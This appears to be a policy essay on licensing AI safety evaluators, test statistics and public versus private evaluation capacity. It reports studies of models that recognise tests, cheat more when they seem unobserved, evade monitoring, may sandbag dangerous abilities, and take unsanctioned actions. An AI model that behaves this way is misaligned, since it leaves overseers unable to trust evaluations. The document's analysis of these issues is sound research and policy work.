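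A test result generalizes if it holds outside the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' results on an OpenAI safety test with their behavior in similar real situations. The test checks whether an AI agent respects warnings it encounters while working. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The real situations matched the test only roughly, and six models is a small sample, but a gap of 37 points could easily change a release decision.

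Tests can also make a model look too safe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model built for long tasks, they saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests.

Accreditation mostly deals with reliability. Kalkar and colleagues observe that an evaluator can apply a method properly even if the method can't support the evaluator's conclusion.

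### What a pass means

Suppose an evaluator gives an AI agent 50 independent tasks in which it could switch off a monitoring system, and it never does. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the agent fails less than about 5.8% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

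Real failure rates can easily be too low for 50 trials to detect reliably. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe attempts to evade monitoring in around 2% of them. An agent with that failure rate would pass all 50 trials 36% of the time. A company that ran 10,000 sessions a day with it could expect about 200 failures daily.

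The calculation also assumes the trials are independent. If the evaluator ran ten scenarios five times each, and the agent always did the same thing in the same scenario, there would effectively be only ten trials, and the limit would rise from 5.8% to 26%.

Repeated attempts also make a passing result less reliable. An agent that fails 5% of the time has about an 8% chance of completing a 50-trial test without a failure. If the developer can take the test ten times and submit the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to 55%. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record their plan before testing begins and to document any changes. A license could also require them to report every run.

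Even 3,000 trials without a failure would cover only conditions like those tested. If all the tasks took ten minutes, they would give no statistical assurance about a task that takes a week. The same problem arises if the agent can tell a test from real work and behaves differently in each.

### Can models recognize tests?

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. Li and colleagues tested 12 of them and scored each by how often it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. In each company's series of closed models, the newest did best.

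Recognizing a test doesn't always change what a model does. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, the models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57–84% of test cases and 5–24% of real ones, Infobae reports. Their guess about the test's purpose mattered more. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. In a follow-up experiment, telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

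*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that fits this pattern. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task with a tempting way to cheat. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. If they hold up, a test that announced its purpose would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating rate by a factor of about five.

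Other researchers have found smaller or less consistent effects. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Knecht and colleagues edited the written reasoning of several open models, adding and removing remarks about being tested, and the models' answers changed little or not at all. Abdelnabi and Salem found effects that varied in size and direction between models. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction, such as adding ten points to every failure rate.

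Models may also recognize a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic looks for signs of this in their internal activity. Anthropic found that recognizing a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic offers little estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers don't know whether to trust the audit more or less.

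Apollo Research found no serious misbehavior in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments (Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*). That was a competent conclusion, and any license should leave evaluators free to conclude that their tests were insufficient.

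Researchers are working on ways to evaluate models that behave differently when they detect a test. Hua and coauthors (2026) trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it would in real use (*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*). This requires access to the model's internals, which most outside evaluators don't get. OpenAI replays real conversations, with users' identities removed, and lets a new model write the next reply (*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*). But according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a model can still notice inconsistencies when a replay includes simulated tools.

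Deliberate underperformance by a model would be harder to handle. Anthropic warns in its 2026 risk report that a model could hide a dangerous ability during a test, either because a person told it to or by its own choice (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

### The measurement trap

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that these problems will keep returning. They build on economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that people who know how they will be measured work on the measure and neglect the goal behind it. Volkswagen, for example, wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how its diesel cars ran during them. Gasser and colleagues think the problem is worse with AI, because a model can learn to do this without anyone telling it to.

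Developers train models to do well on measurable tasks and compete on published scores, so a test gradually becomes a less reliable measure of the ability or danger it once tracked. Test questions can also get into the training data by accident, as OpenAI disclosed about several benchmarks when it released GPT-4. The usual response is to write a harder test. Gasser and colleagues accept that this is necessary but think it helps only until the new test becomes unreliable too.

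They propose three remedies. Regulators should use several measures that constrain one another and avoid combining them into a single score, which can hide a fall in safety behind a rise in ability. Every major evaluation framework should expire on a set date unless someone shows that it still works. Independent reviewers should regularly check the tests for warning signs, such as a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, top models with nearly identical scores, or scores that improve while real-world results don't.

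Gasser and colleagues overstate the case when they write that models learn from an evaluation while it is under way. A model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, and most of the adaptation happens in training. Evaluators can therefore protect a test better than the article suggests, by keeping its questions secret and changing them between models. But secrecy doesn't stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested, so the proposals for expiry dates and regular review still make sense. A license could expire along with the methods it covers, though someone would then have to pay for new methods.

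### The precedent of forensic science

Forensic science shows what can happen when accreditation comes before proof that the methods work. A professional board began certifying American dentists in forensic work, including bite-mark comparison, in the 1970s. Crime laboratories began gaining accreditation in the 1980s, and by 2009 more than 80% of public laboratories had it. Assessors checked staff training, record-keeping and whether analysts followed procedures, but for many methods nobody knew how often a careful analyst would match evidence to the wrong person.

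In 2009, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that DNA analysis was the only forensic method rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person consistently and with a high degree of certainty. The committee still recommended mandatory accreditation, along with research on the methods and a new federal institute to oversee the field.

President Obama's council of scientific advisers looked more closely at individual methods in 2016. It wanted studies in which analysts judged samples whose source the researchers knew.

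| Method | What the 2016 review found |
|---|---|
| DNA from one person, or a simple mixture from two | Valid |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Analysts' subjective methods not valid; software promising within limits |
| Fingerprints | Valid, but false matches could be as common as 1 in 306 in one study and 1 in 18 in another |
| Matching bullets to a gun | Not yet established; only one well-designed study, in which false matches could be as common as 1 in 46 |
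| Matching a footprint to a particular shoe | No meaningful evidence of accuracy |
| Bite marks | Not valid, and unlikely to become so; analysts couldn't even agree reliably on whether an injury was a human bite |

The error rates in the table are upper limits, like the 5.8% in the 50-trial example. The council used upper limits so that a small study with few errors wouldn't make a method look more accurate than anyone had shown it to be.

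Reform was slow and uneven. Congress never created the federal institute. The Justice Department rejected the council's main recommendations, and in 2017 it let a national commission on forensic science expire. But the department later told its analysts to stop claiming their methods had no errors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a body to improve forensic standards, and in a 2023 review the institute concluded that bite-mark analysis lacked sufficient scientific support. That year, Maryland's highest court ruled that a firearms analyst should not have told a jury, without qualification, that bullets came from a particular gun.

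Accreditation did some good in forensic laboratories, since clear records and careful handling of evidence prevent mistakes. But it also made weak methods look scientific, and courts kept admitting them partly because earlier courts had. California could repeat this with AI. Under its new law, an audit that follows a recognized standard counts as relevant evidence in a lawsuit. If judges get used to a weak test, it may be hard to remove.

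### License now, wait, or license less?

Some people would license evaluators now and tighten the rules later. Developers and customers already rely on evaluations, and without licenses they have little basis for telling careful evaluators from careless ones. The history of car safety offers some support for starting early. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how regulators first focused on bad drivers, then on how well cars protect their passengers, and later, in Europe, on pedestrians and cyclists too. Regulators would have saved fewer people if they had waited for a complete definition of a safe car. But they could count road deaths and correct their mistakes, and there is no equivalent count for AI catastrophes.

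The case for waiting rests on three risks. A license could mislead customers into assuming that a licensed evaluator's "pass" means a model is safe. It could lock in today's methods, because an evaluator that has won a license with one set of tests has little reason to replace them. It could also shut out the small specialist groups that AI evaluation depends on heavily, because they can't afford lawyers and compliance staff.

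Waiting to license doesn't prevent false assurance, because developers can already publish favorable results from unlicensed evaluators. Good rules can reduce the burden on small groups. Kalkar and colleagues would let a small evaluator meet the quality requirements with detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations, without a dedicated compliance team. The risk that licensing would lock in current methods is more serious. Expiry dates would only partly solve it, since a busy agency might renew old methods automatically.

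Under a more limited license, the government would vouch for an evaluator's expertise, record-keeping, security and independence, and for its ability to run particular tests, but not for its opinion that a model is safe. This is close to the staged system Kalkar and colleagues propose, in which evaluators must disclose when no reliable method exists for a question, and research institutions carry out studies to validate new methods. A limited license also fits the forensic evidence best, provided every report states which of its methods have been through such a study. Otherwise, customers might treat the license as proof that the methods work, as juries did with forensic laboratories.

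Some campaigners for direct government restrictions on dangerous AI object to the whole evaluation effort. They argue that an evaluation achieves little unless a law makes the developer act on a bad result, and that evaluators have attracted people and donations that could have gone toward campaigning for such a law. They also think developers should have to show that their models are safe, whereas evaluations let them carry on until an outsider shows that a model is dangerous.

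Defenders of evaluators reply that lawmakers can pass a rule more easily when somebody already knows how to check compliance. They argue that evaluators helped bring about laws such as the EU's AI Act and those in California and New York. Illinois would also have found it harder to require annual audits if no outsider had ever examined a frontier developer.

It is hard to tell how much effort evaluations have diverted, because nobody knows what the same people and donors would otherwise have done. The point about the burden of proof is stronger, but a law can deal with it by requiring developers to have positive evidence of safety before a release. A developer then couldn't rely on an evaluator's failure to find a danger in a period as short as the four days SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra.

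### What a license could cover today

| Task | License it now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run a fixed test and report the score with its uncertainty | Yes | Another evaluator can repeat the test |
| Check whether a developer followed its own written rules | Yes | Documents, records and staff can settle most questions |
| Measure how often a model refuses a defined set of prompts | Yes, for that version and those prompts | The claim goes no further than the data |
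| Show that a model has a dangerous ability | Yes | Another evaluator can reproduce a successful demonstration |
| Show that a model lacks a dangerous ability | Not yet | Better prompting might reveal it, or the model might be hiding it |
| Predict how an agent will behave in real use | Not yet | Test results and real behavior can differ widely |
| Declare that a model is safe enough | No | This needs a public decision about acceptable risk |

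The difference between showing that a model has an ability and showing that it lacks one is especially important. In SecureBio's DNA-screening test of GPT-5.6 Sol, one success was enough to show the ability existed. If SecureBio had found nothing, a more skilled team might still have succeeded. A license could let evaluators certify dangers they find but, when they find none, require them to report only that their search was unsuccessful and what time, access and methods they had.

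California's agency could base its criteria for designating evaluators on the four tasks marked "yes". Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would be easier to license if Congress set the acceptable level of risk itself and asked them only to judge how strong the evidence is that a company meets it.

Predicting how models behave in real use could become a licensed task once evaluators have a record of accurate predictions. They would publish an expected failure rate before each release, and someone would compare it with the actual rate afterward. Several accurate predictions in a row, including at least one for a model that turned out to behave badly, would be good evidence that the method works. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between its safety tests and real use. But OpenAI holds the records of how people use its models, so a licensing agency would need access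 to them to check predictions.

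## Should evaluation capacity be public or private?

If licenses expire along with the methods they cover, someone has to keep paying for new methods. Private companies will pay for some, but *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses an economic model to argue that they will pay for too few.

### Why private money falls short

Esposito and Zhang write a published test score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

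where q is the AI system's true quality. The term ξ covers systematic errors, such as the boost a system gets when test questions leak into its training data. The term ε is random noise, and B measures the test's validity. If B falls by half, the noise in the score doubles.

A test question is more valuable the better it separates the best current systems. If they all answer it correctly, or all get it wrong, it can't show which is better. The most useful questions are about as hard as the best systems can manage. Leaks reduce a question's value, but even a test that stays secret becomes less useful as systems improve. Replacing it then costs more, because fewer people can write questions that are hard enough.

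A private test maker pays the whole cost of a new test but captures only a share, α, of its value to society. The rest goes to regulators, customers and members of the public who don't pay for it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that spending I thousand dollars on a test produces benefits worth 100√I thousand dollars. An extra dollar of spending brings 50/√I dollars of benefit, which falls to one dollar when I = 2,500, so society does best by spending $2.5 million on a test worth $5 million. A company with α = 0.2 receives only 20√I thousand dollars of the benefits, so it stops at I = 100. It spends $100,000 on a test worth $1 million to society, and society's net gain is $900,000 instead of $2.5 million.

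The government could fix this without building the test itself. If it paid 80% of the cost, the same company would choose to spend the full $2.5 million.

Esposito and Zhang list the real value of α as an open question, and it probably varies a lot. Vals AI can charge developers for testing their models on legal work, so it captures a sizeable share of the value. The benefits of a test for biological misuse go mostly to people who will never hear of it. The case for public funding is therefore much stronger for safety tests than for commercial rankings.

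To support their claim that experts are scarce, Esposito and Zhang use pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a platform that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI. People doing the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than people doing the easiest quarter, after controlling for field, credentials and experience. But micro1 would gain if governments spent more on expert testers, and the paper has no statement of interests. Two companion papers list an A. Ansari as a coauthor, and micro1's chief executive is Ali Ansari, so there is probably a tie to the company. These are reasons for some caution about the pay figures, but the argument about α doesn't depend on them, because economists have long made the same argument about other public goods.

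### The government institutes so far

Public money helps only if it reaches an organization that can do the work. The table compares four public bodies.

| Body | Mandate | Money and staff | Access to unreleased models | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests frontier models and studies safeguards; no regulatory powers | Roughly $80–90 million a year; more than three times CAISI's staff | By agreement with developers | Research and test results; developers also publish some of its findings |
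| CAISI (US) | Tests models and develops standards; no regulatory powers | $10 million a year, plus a loan | By agreement with developers | No model assessments since June 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | More than 125 staff in 2025, across all its work | Legal power to evaluate models | Mostly rules and guidance |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Researches and tests AI safety from a university | Grew out of a research center launched in 2022 with S$50 million | No known power to demand it | Research and joint test reports |

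The British budget of $80 million to $90 million is an estimate from two comparisons with CAISI. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan, and the British institute's at almost six times as much.

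The extra money seems to have made a difference. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is only a rough measure, since CAISI may have reported problems privately. The money hasn't given the British institute a right to see models, and in September Anthropic declined to submit one.

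Public evaluators can have accidents too. In July 2026, the British institute disclosed 19 events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people (Schwab and colleagues). A government that wants private evaluators to meet security standards should apply the same standards to its own evaluators.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the four, but it buys some of its technical expertise from outside, including biology tests from the consortium that SecureBio belongs to.

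### What governments do well and badly

A legislature can compel a developer to open its models to testing, as the EU has done, while a private evaluator such as METR needs the developer's consent. Governments also hold knowledge that private evaluators can't get. To test whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, an evaluator has to recognize a correct answer, which may be classified. In November 2024, the US institute that became CAISI set up a task force to pool such expertise from several agencies, and the Energy Department's national laboratories joined in the testing, according to *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026).

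Governments also have power as customers. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that nearly signed a contract with an AI company forbidding any "test or review" of its product. The school got the clause removed at the last minute. A US federal agency would have had a stronger position, because federal policy requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to avoid contracts that would prevent such testing.

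A public evaluator also doesn't need clients, so it can deliver bad news without losing its income. But it depends on politicians for its budget. This summer, House members wanted to give CAISI more money, but a procedural rule limited their bill to $20 million a year, Transformer reports.

Low pay is another weakness of public evaluation. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Some experts will accept less money for public work, and CAISI's small staff includes Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work. A government can hire a few such people, but it would struggle to staff a large testing operation on civil service salaries.

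### CAISI and the June 2026 order

CAISI's recent history is a good test of whether a public evaluator can withstand political pressure. The Trump administration renamed the center in 2025 and shifted its emphasis from safety to innovation. In April 2026, the administration removed the center's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to the company (Straight Arrow News, *Third AI leader out in a year*). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

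The center kept testing models, but its results had little influence. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. CAISI appears to have tested the technology a few days earlier, but Transformer attributes the decision mainly to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

That month's executive order gave the main testing role to other agencies. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other "trusted partners", so that access may end well before the public release. The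 order doesn't mention CAISI and requires only consultation with its parent institute.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access. The administration shortened the period after lobbying by industry figures and presidential advisers, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. One of them, the investor David Sacks, said the order would cover only models with a big jump in cyber abilities, not routine updates.

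The public knows little about how this system works. Officials finished the voluntary framework by early August (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but still hadn't published it in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)). They later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

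A cyber test needs secret questions, but there seems to be less reason to hide the procedures for gaining access and choosing partners. In Esposito and Zhang's model, publishing a test's procedures makes the test more valid because outsiders can then hold its maker accountable.

The White House also planned to take three senior officials from CAISI and have them report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed. Critics told the Associated Press that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect the move to bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since the White House could protect the center's budget while controlling what it publishes.

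More changes may follow, as a White House group led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to AI risks (TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*). Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating AI mainly as a security matter neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

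Within about a year, CAISI, a skilled public evaluator, lost its leaders, its right to publish and much of its influence, without any change in the law. Congress could make this harder to repeat by passing the AI Security and Innovation Act, a pending bill that would write CAISI's role into law. Lawmakers could go further by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the center to publish a summary of every assessment. Britain's institute might need similar protection, because a future government could be less supportive.

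### What private evaluators add

Private and nonprofit evaluators can pay more and grow faster than a government office, as METR's salaries and Vals AI's hiring show. They use different methods, so one may catch what another misses. This variety also protects the public from political interference. When the administration stopped CAISI from publishing in June, SecureBio and METR could still publish their findings on GPT-5.6 Sol.

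Their main weakness is that they depend on developers, who can limit their access or stop working with them. Hatheway proposes a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding from governments and donors. This would let more researchers repeat companies' tests on released models. But it wouldn't give them access to unreleased models, because developers can refuse to share those with even the best-funded institute unless a law or contract requires it.

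Private test makers also face pressure over what to measure. Esposito and Zhang point out that a developer has more reason to influence a test as more depends on the score. The developer could fund questions on subjects where its models do well, or encourage the test maker to retire questions they fail, all without falsifying anything.

A strong reason to keep both public and private evaluators is that the same people can't easily block both. Politicians can silence a public evaluator, while the threat to a private one comes from developers, who can deny it access to their models.

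### Who should do which job?

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to develop a test. A government can build it, work with a contractor or give grants to outside groups, or an AI company can build it. The paper proposes nine criteria and sorts candidate developers in two steps, first by whether they are capable of the work and then by whether they are suitable. The most capable candidate might be unsuitable because of a conflict of interest.

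Here is how that sorting might work for five kinds of test.

| Test | Who is capable? | Who is most suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with nuclear weapons | Government laboratories with classified knowledge | Government |
| Secret questions on biological misuse | A few specialist groups, such as SecureBio | A contractor paid by government |
| New ways to catch models hiding their abilities | Many research groups, including developers | Several outside groups with grants |
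| Early warnings during training | The developer, which sees the model first | The developer, if outsiders repeat key tests before release |
| Ability to do paid legal or financial work | Commercial evaluators, such as Vals AI | Commercial evaluators, paid by customers where possible |

Thurnherr and colleagues also recommend shared public tools, accreditation, clear guidelines, and brokers who connect outside evaluators with AI companies. A broker would be especially useful to a small group that has a good test but no contacts at OpenAI or Anthropic.

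Different bodies can develop a test, run it and act on the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the June order for letting the NSA both set the standard for covered models and apply it, with no outside body to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't need developers' money.

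This would make assessors independent of AI companies but not of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors some of these centers. If one of them disagreed with the NSA's judgment, it would be criticizing its own sponsor. It would be freer to disagree if it also reported to the congressional intelligence committees, or if another department paid for the assessment.

For most safety tests, the best arrangement is probably for governments to fund the tests, several competing groups to write and run them, and a public authority to decide what to do about the results. A pooled industry fund could supply some of the money, as long as developers didn't control it.

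### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have to rely on models built by foreign companies that they can't license or tax. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 such jurisdictions, including the EU, and looked for rules on assessing risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses and reporting incidents. Sixteen had rules or policies in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were legally binding. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU had a binding law requiring developers to evaluate their models.

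The analyst Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that these countries can't realistically constrain American developers and should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. This is sensible for many risks. A health ministry can test a medical chatbot in local languages before hospitals use it, without help from the company that trained the model. But a country that acts only after a model is released can't prevent the release of one that is good at designing biological weapons.

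Testing released models can be cheap. Adan and colleagues examined who designed 12 African evaluation projects and who controlled their money, data and computers. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organization, used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours on high-end chips to study how much training data speech recognition needs. A South African team with no outside funding used university computers, supplemented by commercial cloud services, to test how well models judge sentiment. Both teams controlled their project's design and resources, and theirs were the only projects that Adan and colleagues rated highly independent.

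Other African teams designed their own tests but relied on companies' free credits to run them. One had to combine five short-term sources of computing. Adan and colleagues rated these projects only partly independent, because a provider could decline to renew its support. They acknowledge that their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat a test, so the link between control of resources and independence follows partly from that definition.

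A lack of computing power isn't always the main obstacle to evaluating AI. Hospitals in five African countries contributed scans to a Barcelona-led study of AI for fetal ultrasound, but no African institution designed the evaluation or did the analysis. The study needed only one consumer-grade graphics chip, so the hospitals would have needed trained evaluators and a say in what the study measured rather than more free computing.

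None of the 12 projects reported access to a model before its release, and none had all three of a permanent team, its own computers and several years of funding. Kenya's AI Safety Institute comes closest, with a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but public records don't show that it has its own computers.

### What countries have achieved together

International pooling has produced useful research but little independent capacity. By comparing their work, the national institutes found errors in one another's methods that none had caught alone. They have also covered more languages than one institute could manage. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, Kenyan staff reviewed answers in Kiswahili, and participants found that some models added disclaimers but still gave partial harmful instructions.

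The later exercise on AI agents showed why local reviewers need more control. According to Adan and colleagues, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and no Indian institute took part. The lead institutes supplied the scoring tools, so the people best able to spot a scoring error in Kiswahili had little control over how the scoring worked.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. They also recommend funding over several years, so that a team doesn't disappear when a project ends. Both changes would help institutes learn to run a whole evaluation themselves. The network could start with downloadable models, which institutes can test without the developer's permission.

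Getting unreleased models will be harder, because the network has no power to demand them. Several governments could make better use of their power as customers by all requiring in their contracts that a recognized evaluator test each model before release and share its findings with them. A developer that refused would lose all of their business. A small country acting alone would have much less bargaining power.
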